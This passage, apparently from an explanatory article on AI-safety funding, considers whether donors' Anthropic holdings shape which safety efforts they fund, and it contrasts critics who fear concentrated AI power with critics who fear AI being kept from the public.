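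Grant records could help show how much donors' Anthropic holdings affect what they fund. Disclosure rules and safety testing need not lower Anthropic's share price, and may even support it by burdening smaller competitors. A binding halt to training the most advanced models would almost certainly lower it. Williams's suspicion will look justified if donors with large Anthropic holdings pay for research, testing and disclosure campaigns but consistently refuse groups that want a halt, and much weaker if they also fund campaigns for a halt.

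Both sets of critics object to a few people holding power over AI. Sankar wrote that the only thing these "overlapping institutions and fortunes" agree on is that "you should not be in control". The statement's signers accused Anthropic of amassing power for the greater good, and kouteiheika feared that the rich and powerful would monopolize the technology. But the critics want opposite remedies. A safety group that cut its ties to Anthropic and campaigned for a halt might satisfy Williams, but it would give Sankar a better example of a movement trying to keep AI from the public.
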